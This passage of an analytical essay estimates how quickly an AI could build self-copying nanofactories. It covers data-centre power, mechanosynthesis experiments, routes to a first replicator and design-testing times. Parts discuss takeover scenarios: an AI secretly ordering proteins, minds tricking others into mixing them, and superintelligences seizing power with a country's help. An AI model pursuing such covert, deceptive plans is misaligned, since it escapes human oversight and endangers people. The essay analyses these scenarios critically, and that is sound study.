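Site equipment also uses power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by default multiplies the power of the computers by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, which would raise 88 GW to between 106 and 123 GW. In September, the same ranking listed Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also lists it as the world's largest. The project would need more than a hundred sites of that size.

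| Hardware | Power |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.95 GW |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, with supporting equipment | about 30 GW |
| All the world's data centres, average for 2026 | about 65 GW |
| Reference case, racks only | 88 GW |
| Reference case, with cooling and other site equipment | 106–123 GW |

Epoch AI estimated the 30 GW by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The chips alone would draw over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 65 GW is the average power implied by Gartner's forecast for conventional servers, AI servers and cooling, which together come to 565 TWh (own arithmetic).

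A 451 Research forecast reported by Quartz (2026) looks inconsistent with this, since it gives 75.8 GW in 2026 for the United States alone. That figure is presumably the load that power grids must be ready for, rather than average use. On either measure, the reference case would need more power than the largest national fleet of data centres.

Newer racks would need even more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, or about 125 watts per kilogram at the weight Hashrate Index gives. Supermicro plans for 1,152 GPUs in every 5 megawatts of site power, while NVIDIA says its own site design fits 40,000 into 100 megawatts. At those ratios, a million tonnes of Vera Rubin racks would need between 99 and 172 gigawatts (own arithmetic). If nanofactories made the frames and cooling parts lighter, each tonne of racks would hold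 more processors and draw more power.

### Running power lasts

A GB300 rack running at 88 watts per kilogram takes 13 days to use 100 megajoules per kilogram, the reference energy a nanofactory would need to build it. A million tonnes of these racks would take 28 TWh to build and about 770 TWh a year to run. Gas-fired power stations could supply the running energy by burning roughly 4% of the world's gas production every year, while construction would take 0.14% of one year's production, once (own arithmetic).

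A project can therefore have enough power to build its computers but not enough to run them all. With 1% of the world's electricity, or 35 GW, the reference case takes 45 days. But 35 GW can run only about 400,000 tonnes of GB300 racks, even if none of it goes to cooling or further construction. The other 600,000 tonnes would stand idle (own arithmetic).

If the servers start work as soon as they are built, they gradually take power away from construction:

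d*M*/d*t* = (*P* − *r* × *M*) / *E*

Here *M* is the mass of servers, *P* the power supply, *r* the running power per kilogram and *E* the build energy. Given plenty of factories, the stock of servers would reach half of its 400,000-tonne limit in about nine days and 90% in a month (own arithmetic). Faster factories would not raise the limit. To compute more, the AI would need more power or computers that do more work per joule, so energy efficiency is a better reason to want molecular computers than their low weight.

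A project that grew on its own solar collectors would avoid this shortage. In the case with Phoenix's lightweight collectors and a doubling time of about four days, a million tonnes of factories and collectors would supply about 1.8 terawatts, about 20 times what a million tonnes of GB300 racks would draw (own arithmetic). The owner could stop the factories and connect the collectors to the servers, though the servers would need energy storage or other sites to keep running at night. Powering the servers is a problem mainly for projects that temporarily draw electricity from the grid or burn stored fuel during a short burst of growth.

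### What more hardware would buy

In Ord's relation, *L* = *C* × *A*, doubling the computing power doubles the amount of AI labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the owner could use the extra computing power to run more copies, run smarter models or give each model longer to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, with only modest differences in brain size. That suggests that smarter models could be worth more than extra copies, but it is an analogy with people and doesn't show how much computing power a smarter model would need.

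Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after roughly quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years. The reference case, made up of GB300 racks, would have about 70 times as much computing power, which OpenAI would reach in only about three more years at that rate. An AI starting from a 1 kg seed would need almost 24 of the 30 doublings before its factories weighed as much as racks with the computing power of OpenAI's 2025 fleet (own arithmetic).

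MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training computing as GPT-2, an OpenAI model released four years earlier that wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text. "Effective" computing accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. On a logarithmic scale, a 70-fold increase is about a third of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (own arithmetic). It could make an AI considerably more capable, but the comparison gives no reason to expect 70 times the capability.

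Work that has to happen in sequence limits what extra machines can do. If a fraction *p* of a project can run in parallel, then using *N* times as many machines speeds it up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With 70 times the hardware, a project that is 99% parallel runs 41 times faster, and one that is 90% parallel runs only nine times faster (own arithmetic). In research, the sequential part includes waiting for one experiment before choosing the next. Thousands of copies of the same AI may also have the same ideas and repeat each other's work.

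Communication is also slower than calculation. A Rubin GPU can exchange data with the others in its rack about seven times faster than with those in other racks. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and one GPU could perform nearly 900 trillion operations in that time (own arithmetic). In the reference case, the computers would have to be spread over many sites to get enough power and cooling. This arrangement suits millions of separate AI researchers better than one very large model whose parts must constantly exchange results.

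MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits. Even with enough power, chip production, data and signal delays within the hardware could still limit training. Nanofactories might remove the limits on power and chips, but they would not supply new training data or make signals travel faster than light.

There is still little evidence on AI research itself. Chan and colleagues left open whether a shortage of computing for experiments would hold it back. If it would, new hardware should be more valuable than Ord's relation alone implies, because it can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. The gain would come mostly from testing many ideas at once. An experiment that needs a month of training would still take about a month, unless the extra processors could share the work of that run.

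## Building the first working replicator

All the times given for the reference case start from a working seed, which nobody has built. The seed need not weigh a kilogram, since Phoenix estimated that a single microscopic fabricator could grow into his desktop factory in about 40 days. But the first fabricator would have to be built with tools that cannot copy themselves. Engineers have proposed three routes: placing atoms with a microscope, building with proteins or DNA and then with stiffer materials, and having machines build ever smaller machines.

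### Placing atoms with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip about a nanometre above a surface. A small voltage drives electrons across the gap, and the current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can map individual atoms. The tip can also move atoms, and in 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name in xenon. But xenon binds only weakly to a surface, and a machine part needs atoms that form strong bonds.

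Silicon atoms do form such bonds. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes a 2003 experiment in which a team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. In another experiment, in 2008, researchers drew patterns at room temperature by swapping single atoms between a tip and a surface. In experiments like these, the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is hard to know, and each contact may change it.

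Hydrogen lithography starts with silicon whose surface is covered in hydrogen atoms. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and a gas then reacts only with the bare spots. Researchers have made single-atom transistors this way (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*). But the gas molecules land at random angles, and atomically precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

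The newest results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle as co-authors. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a web page about the work of company scientist Damian Allis, the company began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017.

CBN's microscope reverses the usual arrangement. Its moving probe ends in a flat silicon surface tens of nanometres across, and tall molecules are scattered over the wafer opposite. When the flat surface passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip, so the microscope records an image of the probe. The molecules also serve as tools for working on the probe. Moving the probe to another molecule changes the tool, and the new molecule can be used to image the changes made with the last one.

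Each tool has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top, three legs that bond to the wafer, and a head of two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, leaving a very reactive end. After lining this end up with the target, the operator sets the voltage to zero and brings the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, the operator tries again 0.05 nanometres closer. A change in the image shows that atoms have moved.

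With no voltage, the motion of the surfaces has to drive the reaction. Barrera and colleagues calculate that removing a hydrogen atom has an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are too far apart. The barrier shrinks as the surfaces approach each other and finally disappears, so the atom moves across even in extreme cold.

The table combines their result with results from Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, and Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. Four kelvin is −269 °C, and 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is −196 °C.

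| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | very low | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
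| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

Cowie and colleagues also drew an X from nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The longest chain they made has four carbon atoms. The four carbon steps in the table produce a pattern of eight atoms. At the reported rates, about 70% of attempts would complete all four steps without an error (own calculation).

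### What decides whether the atom stays

When a tool has bonded to the surface, the carbon pair sits between the tool's germanium atom and a silicon atom in the workpiece. As the operator pulls the tool back, one of the bonds has to break. The carbon stays on the workpiece if its bond to germanium breaks, but if its bond to silicon breaks, it comes away with the tool and leaves the workpiece unchanged. The silicon atom can also come out of the workpiece with the carbon still attached.

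Blue and colleagues calculate 5.21 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.18 for the bond between carbon and silicon, which are too close to predict which would break first. The three bonds that hold the silicon atom in place are much weaker, at 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts each. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind only about half the time.

Two changes made the outcome much more reliable. Cowie and colleagues used the same kind of tool on hydrogen-covered silicon, first removing two hydrogen atoms to make a place for the carbon, and the success rate rose to 93%. Blue and colleagues wanted to remove silicon, so they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs. The new bond, at 5.49 electronvolts, never broke, and the silicon came out. They used this tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. In one case a stray silicon atom remained on the surface,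 and they picked it up in a further step.

*Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter, argues that these results support Drexler against Smalley, who had said that a reactive fragment would stick to the tool instead of coming off where it should. That seems right for these reactions, but the results do not show that a suitable tool exists for every reaction a factory needs. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, also called Smalley's chemical objections flawed, but he could not see why Drexler's schemes should extend to nearly all materials.

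The results also fall far short of demonstrating the reliability an assembler would need. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2% (own arithmetic), whereas Drexler's small assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. Inspecting every step and repairing mistakes would help but also slow the work.

Speed is already a serious problem. Freitas's two-armed replicator contains at least 70 million atoms, about four million times as many as the X. If a microscope placed one carbon pair a minute, which would be quick for a process that takes a new image after each attempt, placing that many atoms would take 67 years. Each transfer also uses up a tool, but this is a smaller problem because 35 million tools spaced 100 nanometres apart would fit on about a third of a square millimetre (own arithmetic).

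Some caution about the evidence is warranted because it comes from one company that wants to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues treat their underlying data as intellectual property and do not publish them. Confirmation by an independent laboratory would be very valuable.

### Why diamond is harder

The best-known nanofactory designs require placing carbon on diamond rather than on silicon. Freitas, Merkle and others spent years simulating tools for this, including a stiff cage in which two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* explains the difficulty they found in releasing the pair. Bonding it to the diamond is easy because this releases about 3 electronvolts once they touch. Pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind takes about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply, but lifting the carbon off again takes about 1 electronvolt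 less.

In the early simulations, the germanium tool failed to deposit the carbon pair 4 times in 5, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. In the essay, the computational physicist who writes as titotal found this unlikely, because the atoms would have to end up in the higher-energy arrangement on every attempt.

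CBN's experiments used a different tool on a different surface, so they cannot settle the question. But they give a reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction, because success rates were 54% on one silicon surface and 93% on another despite nearly equal bond energies.

The simulations also showed that two of these tools would fuse if their carbon pairs met, and that a tool could spoil itself by pulling hydrogen off a neighbour, so a factory with many tools would have to keep them apart.

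Moriarty tried to do the experiment. He had criticised the diamond proposals in 2004, and his correspondence with Freitas led him to join the project, which began in 2008. After ten months, his group had a few poorly resolved images of the diamond surface and had not placed any carbon. He told titotal that the tip was a large part of the problem. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C.

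His group changed to silicon and made a mechanical switch out of surface atoms. CBN also chose silicon and cleans its probes by heating them to the same temperature. Using silicon made the experiments possible, but it also means the results do not yet apply to the diamond machinery in most of the growth estimates.

The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to have tools working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030, but progress has been much slower. In *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle date their main research proposal both 2008 and 2025, so much of the plan was probably written before the experiments. In 2023 titotal judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". That verdict no longer holds for mechanosynthesis in general, because CBN has since published papers on it, but the diamond surface remains a problem.

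### Starting with proteins and DNA

In his first paper on molecular machines, in 1981, Drexler proposed designing proteins as the first tools. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by mail, follows the same route. This route is attractive because much of the manufacturing already exists. Cells make proteins and DNA with every atom in its place, and companies will make either from a sequence the customer supplies. The molecules also fold and join by themselves, so nobody has to build them one at a time. A millionth of a gram of a typical folded DNA structure contains more than 100 billion copies (own arithmetic).

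Protein design has advanced greatly since 1981. In 2020 the program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Yudkowsky had estimated that the first primitive device would come about a week after an AI could solve protein folding. Software can now predict many folds, but no such device has followed. He could fairly reply that he meant an AI able to design whole working machines. In that case, most of the difficulty lies in the design work, and solving the folding problem gives little indication of how long that work would take.

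DNA is easier to design with than protein because its pairing rules are simple. Researchers have folded DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. In 2018 researchers in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm about 25 nanometres long between chosen positions. A British team made a smaller arm from ordinary organic molecules, which picks up, moves and releases a molecular cargo when the experimenters change the acidity of the solution.

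Synthetic cells come closer to replication. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with 473 genes that doubles in about three hours. They made its DNA in the laboratory but put it into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes, enzymes and outer membrane. The experiment is excellent evidence that people can rewrite a replicator's instructions, but much weaker evidence that they can build a replicator from scratch.

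### From soft parts to stiff ones

A soft replicator in water would not be the nanofactory of the reference case. The difference is mainly one of stiffness. Heat makes the end of an arm tremble by roughly

*x* = √(*k*_B*θ* / *k*)

for thermal energy *k*_B*θ* and stiffness *k*. An arm of 30 newtons per metre, which Drexler's error rate requires, trembles by about 0.01 nanometres at room temperature. Protein is a few hundred times less stiff than diamond. An arm of the same shape made of protein would tremble by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (own arithmetic), and so it could not choose between neighbouring atoms.

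Enzymes hold the reacting atoms in a close-fitting pocket rather than at the end of a long arm. This makes enzymes precise, but each pocket suits only a few reactions. A factory would need either a new enzyme for each step or a stiffer machine.

Drexler proposes building intermediate machines first. GiveWell describes one such machine, a printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules and work in solution. Light signals would control its head, which would move along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen spot, the head would remove a protective chemical group so that a building block drifting in the solution could bind there. Because the head would not have to hold the block, it could be far less precise than an arm that places atoms. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), which came from a workshop, also includes a molecular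 printer among its proposals. One version positions molecular blocks directly, and another activates chosen reaction sites, much as Drexler's printer would.

The hard part is using the soft printer to make a stiffer machine, then using that one to make a machine stiff enough to build diamond. Phoenix has pointed to polymers that fold into shape and then form extra bonds between their strands, which would make them more rigid. But diamond-building tools need a vacuum, so at some stage a machine built in water must enclose a dry, empty workspace. Titotal doubts that biological machines would help much with the chemistry, since a soft, trembling arm seems a worse mount for a reactive tool than a computer-controlled probe. This criticism is strongest for a direct jump from protein to diamond. A long series of small improvements in stiffness might avoid the problem, although nobody has shown that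 such a series exists.

### Building smaller machines with larger ones

The physicist Richard Feynman described the third route in a 1959 talk. An operator would control a pair of mechanical hands a quarter of normal size and use them to build a small workshop, including another pair of hands a quarter the size of the first. Ten such reductions would shrink a ten-centimetre part to about 100 nanometres (own calculation).

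The problems would change from step to step as the parts got smaller. Shrinking a part by a factor of a million reduces its surface area by a factor of 10¹² and its weight by 10¹⁸, so surface forces become a million times more important relative to weight, and a nut might stay stuck to the spanner. Accuracy is an even bigger problem. A good workshop can make a ten-centimetre part to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The same relative accuracy in a 100-nanometre part would be 0.01 nanometres, less than a tenth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms (own arithmetic). Cutting and grinding no longer make sense at that scale, and the tiny hands would have to place atoms by mechanosynthesis.

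Lithography, the process that chip plants use, also has this limit. It can draw billions of features a few tens of nanometres wide, but it draws in flat layers and does not control where each atom goes, so it cannot replace mechanosynthesis.

Lithography could still make mechanosynthesis faster. Barrera and colleagues already use lithography and etching to make their silicon probes. Around 2000, IBM built a chip with 1,024 tiny probes that stored data as dents in plastic. If each probe in an array of that size could place one carbon pair per minute, the array would place 70 million atoms in 24 days, while a single probe would take 67 years (own arithmetic). But the probes would make separate pieces, and something would then have to join them into a machine. The most plausible plan probably combines the three routes, with lithography supplying many probes and custom chemistry supplying their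 tools.

### Jones's objections

Richard Jones, a British physicist, has made some of the most careful criticisms of Drexler's designs. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a mid-2000s post on his blog Soft Machines, he agrees that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors or violations of physical law. But he thinks its supporters badly underestimate strong surface forces and the constant jostling of Brownian motion, especially for machines that have to work in ordinary conditions. He also complains that many vital parts remain "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism.

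On thermal motion, Drexler's supporters can cite stiffness calculations and the 2008 experiment, which placed atoms at room temperature. The experiment is good evidence that heat does not prevent precise placement, but its tip was part of a large instrument with a rigid frame, which is easier to hold steady than an arm 100 nanometres long.

Working in the cold would reduce thermal vibration, as it does in CBN's microscope, but refrigerating a factory would take a lot of energy. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 77 kelvin to room temperature, and 74 joules to move it from 4 kelvin. The reference case, with a build energy of 100 MJ/kg and 1% of the world's electricity, takes 45 days without refrigeration. It would take about four and a half months if the factories had to release all their heat at 77 kelvin, and nearly seven years at 4 kelvin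 (own arithmetic). The seed could therefore work cold, but the factories it builds would have to work warm, or at least well above the temperature of liquid helium.

Surface forces could make moving parts stick together. The usual answer is to cover every part with hydrogen, which leaves no free bonds, and to hold the parts apart with stiff mountings. The hydrogen also helps to prevent the rearrangement into graphite that can occur on bare diamond. Moriarty, in the comments on Jones's post, regards hydrogen-covered diamond as a good choice because it is one of the few surfaces that keep their regular structure. Silicon rearranges more easily. When Blue and colleagues removed one atom from each of two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms moved and formed a new pair across the gap. A designer would have to predict such changes at every stage of construction, when many bonds are still open.

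Phoenix's answer to friction is superlubricity, in which two hard surfaces slide with very little resistance because their atoms do not line up and the forces between them largely cancel. The effect is real, but it depends on clean surfaces and a good fit, so a whole gearbox might still not run smoothly for years.

In the same discussion, Phoenix argued that the choice of chemistry doesn't matter much for many applications, and that the ability to do engineering design is more important. Moriarty replied that every system would have its own detailed surface chemistry problems, and that an entire technology could fail if its basic reactions did not work. Experiments so far support Moriarty on this point. Changing one atom in a tool completely altered the result, and each new reaction in a factory may need similar work.

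Jones's broader objection is economic. Even if diamond machines are possible, he expects softer or more conventional technologies to deliver many of the same benefits sooner. That could discourage people from investing in a seed, but it matters less to an AI that wants the seed for its rapid growth rather than its first products.

### What independent reviewers concluded

Most outside reviewers consider the question open. Britain's Royal Society was the most dismissive, saying it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible. GiveWell notes that the society's discussion was only two pages long, drew on a handful of sources, and seemed to be about Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for the individual reactions, but not for the machines.

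GiveWell interviewed specialists and reported in 2015 that most thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, but that they disagreed about how to reach it. Drexler, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone favoured soft materials, though Jones doubted that these would lead to hard machines. Moriarty preferred scanning probes. More recently, Jacob's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* found the book's mathematics good enough to be interesting, even if real machines turned out slower or weaker, but counted only a handful of relevant experiments.

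In a debate over titotal's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamond nanofactory is possible at all, while titotal gave 0 to 10%. Both gave about a 95% chance that some artificial replicator more impressive than present-day life is possible if designers can use any material, although titotal would not guess how impressive. An argument for fast growth should therefore not depend on diamond, but most published copying times do.

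Estimates of the seed time are just as uncertain. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that powerful systems might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement about the route. The other specialists expected it to take longer, and titotal guessed at least 60 years at the 2023 pace of research. A decade is about 240 times as long as the 15 days of growth in the reference case (own arithmetic). These estimates are for human researchers. A superintelligence might work much faster, but it would have to supply the same missing parts.

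### What a seed still lacks

Besides reliable chemistry, a seed needs a way to read instructions, sort its materials and assemble a complete copy of itself. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates a system of six kinds of machine that do this with small cubes. One machine sorts the cubes, others load them onto carriers, a decoder matches the carriers to a coded tape, and a builder glues the cubes together in the order on the tape. Two more copy the tape, as in von Neumann's scheme.

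The simulation is a useful check on the logic, but it assumes away most of the physics. The supply of cubes is practically unlimited, glued cubes never come apart, nothing rotates, and there is no gravity or viscosity. Some cubes can already push, glue or recognise others, and Lano leaves open how to make them. Their counterparts in a nanofactory would be the motors, tools and sensors that are still missing.

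The table gives the state of each capability. "Absent" means nobody has shown the capability in an artificial system of the required kind, even if living cells can do something similar.

| Capability | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen atom | Demonstrated | Hydrogen and silicon atoms, at very low temperatures |
| Add carbon at a chosen place | Demonstrated | Carbon pairs on prepared silicon, with 84% to 97% success |
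| Find and correct a misplaced atom | Demonstrated | A stray silicon atom removed under a microscope |
| Build up carbon on diamond | Simulated | Conflicting results for the germanium tool |
| Reload a used tool | Simulated | Theoretical work by Freitas and Merkle |
| Make stiff gears, bearings and pumps | Simulated | Computer designs containing thousands of atoms |
| Move parts with a molecule-sized arm | Demonstrated for soft arms, simulated for stiff ones | DNA and organic arms in solution |
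| Run many atom-placing tools at once | Absent | Probe arrays have only made dents in plastic |
| Read instructions, sort parts and assemble a copy | Simulated | Lano's machines, with ready-made cubes |
| Make every one of its own parts from feedstock | Absent | Living cells only |

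## How fast designs could be tested and corrected

Many of the parts a seed still lacks exist only as simulations. Turning a simulation into a working machine usually means building it, finding out why it fails and changing the design. The time an AI would need for this is the least certain part of the total time estimate, and it is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about most.

### What human developers expected

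In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas estimated that a well-focused programme could produce a simple desktop nanofactory in its sixteenth year, for about $900 million. The programme would spend $1–5 million a year for five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and about $100 million a year after that. These phases add up to $625–825 million, less than his total (own arithmetic). He warned that a poorly focused project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

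The main goal of the first five years was to place carbon at chosen positions on a diamond surface. Freitas thought this would cost about $5 million, but researchers have still only simulated it.

The table compares his estimate with others. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes the two from the 1990s.

| Who | Estimate for a working system | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as of 1995 | around 2015 | none given |
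| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2010 at the latest | none given |
| Freitas | 16 years, perhaps 32 | about $900 million, perhaps ten times more |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | commercial products by 2030 | more money than it received |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015 | possibly within a decade | substantial investment and an agreed route |
| titotal, 2023 | at least 60 years, if ever | research continues at its 2023 pace |

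The missed dates show that enthusiasts can be badly wrong about the timing of a technology they have studied closely. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected to have demonstrated single reactions, built complex structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, but its experimenters gave up on diamond during the first of these steps. The missed dates do not show how long a fully funded effort would take, because nobody has paid for one.

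### Rounds and time per round

Suppose a round consists of designing something, making it, testing it and learning enough to choose the next design. If each round depends on the result of the one before, the design time is

*t*(design) = *R* × *d*

where *R* is the number of rounds that must follow one another and *d* is the average time per round. The table gives the result for some round numbers (own arithmetic).

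| Rounds in sequence | One hour each | One day each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 4 days | 14 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 83 years |

An AI could complete a thousand rounds of testing and correction in about six weeks if each round took an hour. In the same period, it could complete about 40 rounds if each took a day, but only one if each took a month.

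A few slow rounds can take up most of the time. If 90 rounds take a day each and ten take a month each because the laboratory has to make a new tool molecule or instrument, the total is 13 months. The ten slow rounds account for about three-quarters of that (own arithmetic).

Freitas's 16 years equal 192 rounds of one month each. An AI would have to complete each round in three and a half hours to finish all 192 in four weeks (own arithmetic). It could also save time by needing fewer rounds, or by making them both fewer and faster.

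In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that people who disagree about an intelligence explosion write down the returns they expect from each investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could count against those expectations. His announcement of the work, *New report*, lists the question of how much the tools for sensing and manipulating the world would limit a faster thinker, which bears directly on *d*.

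### The case for slow progress

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal contrasts nanoscale research with the game of Go. A computer can play a hundred thousand games a minute, so an AI can learn from an enormous number of mistakes in a day. A chemistry experiment needs parts, deliveries, clean samples and working instruments. Even a high-quality simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Thinking faster between experiments would not speed up any of this.

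Testing may also take many rounds, because nanoscale experiments fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The theorists who designed tools for diamond did not anticipate how hard it would be to restore a damaged microscope tip. Often much of the work is finding out why the last experiment failed, and titotal gives the example of a colleague accidentally contaminating the samples. An AI that received only the measurements might need several more experiments to tell contamination from a flaw in its design.

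Freitas is far more hopeful about nanofactories, but his experience supports part of this argument. He told the Lifeboat Foundation that people would be surprised by how many plausible mechanosynthesis reactions "turn out not to work so well upon closer inspection". He expected similar trouble at every later stage. He was also very sceptical of Phoenix's suggestion that a working assembler could become a full nanofactory within weeks or months. The factory would need systems that a single assembler lacks, for moving feedstock, switching between production lines and dealing with rejected parts. Engineers would have to build prototypes of each system, test them and often redesign them.

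If Freitas is right, design work continues after the seed first copies itself, and every redesign would lengthen the time it takes to get from one fabricator to a desktop factory, which Phoenix puts at 40 days.

Titotal also sees a dilemma for an AI working in secret. If it hired people to run experiments, the work would go at a human pace. To avoid relying on people, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build. Titotal expects construction to take more than a few years, and the AI could not speed it up with nanotechnology it did not yet have.

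Kokotajlo disputed both parts of the dilemma. He imagined a million superintelligences with the help of a cooperative country. People would follow their exact instructions, so the work could go faster than it would in an ordinary research group. He thought such a project could build a specialised automated laboratory in a year or two, and perhaps in less than a year. He gave roughly even odds that it could develop impressive self-copying nanotechnology within a few years, but admitted this was a wild guess and thought titotal's numbers were guesses too.

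This disagreement is fairly narrow, because Kokotajlo was defending a timescale of years, not weeks. He also assumed that the AIs already had a country's help. That would matter greatly to a claim about seizing power but much less to one about hardware, since an AI that openly controlled good laboratories could still want a nanofactory to multiply its computers.

### How a superintelligence might need fewer rounds

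Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* makes the opposite case. A civilisation of very intelligent people receives a message encoded in flickering stars, at one bit per second. The message is a series of video frames from another universe, with ten years between frames. By the time the first few arrive, the people have worked out much of that universe's physics. The senders are slow and not very bright, and they eventually let the people communicate with them. The people get access to the aliens' internet, learn more from the aliens' published experiments than the aliens had, and solve the alien equivalent of protein folding. They then order proteins from alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing them. The proteins form simple machines, which build better ones.

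Getting from first contact to nanomachines takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years for the people doing the thinking. The people therefore have about 60 billion years to think for every year that passes for the aliens. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, would have about 8,200 years of thinking time in three days (own arithmetic).

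The story is an illustration and not evidence, since Yudkowsky decides that the first machines work. But he bases it on a sound point about information. A yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Telling *H* equally likely possibilities apart therefore takes at least

*R* = log₂ *H*

such results. Twenty perfectly chosen tests could identify one design problem among a million (own arithmetic). Human researchers need far more than the minimum because they choose experiments less well and overlook much of what the results imply. Yudkowsky thinks people are so far from the limit that its existence says almost nothing about what a superintelligence could do.

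Real experiments fall short of this ideal, which requires that the right explanation be among those considered, that the test divide them evenly, and that the result be reliable. Greater intelligence would only partly overcome these problems. Yudkowsky also notes that a measurement gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If no existing data depend on how a particular tool behaves on diamond, the AI can't learn that behavior by thinking about those data. It would have to calculate the answer from physics or do the experiment.

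Yudkowsky also claims in the story that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. Their disagreement matters little for nanofactories, because physicists already know the basic equations that govern atoms and an AI could look them up. The hard part is working out what those equations imply for a complicated machine.

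In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but they say this probably would not hinder a superintelligence much. They also point to algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that already copy themselves. But algae are little help in estimating how many rounds of testing a designer would need, because evolution produced them through a vast number of trials.

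In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also compares doubts about nanotechnology with earlier doubts about protein folding. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, a question he heard less often after AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold's success shows that a problem can look impossible to calculate and still have a practical solution. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, whereas the mechanosynthesis results in the previous section's table come from 739 attempts (own arithmetic). An AI would have to produce a comparable dataset or find a method that needs much less data.

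### Wide margins and faster tools

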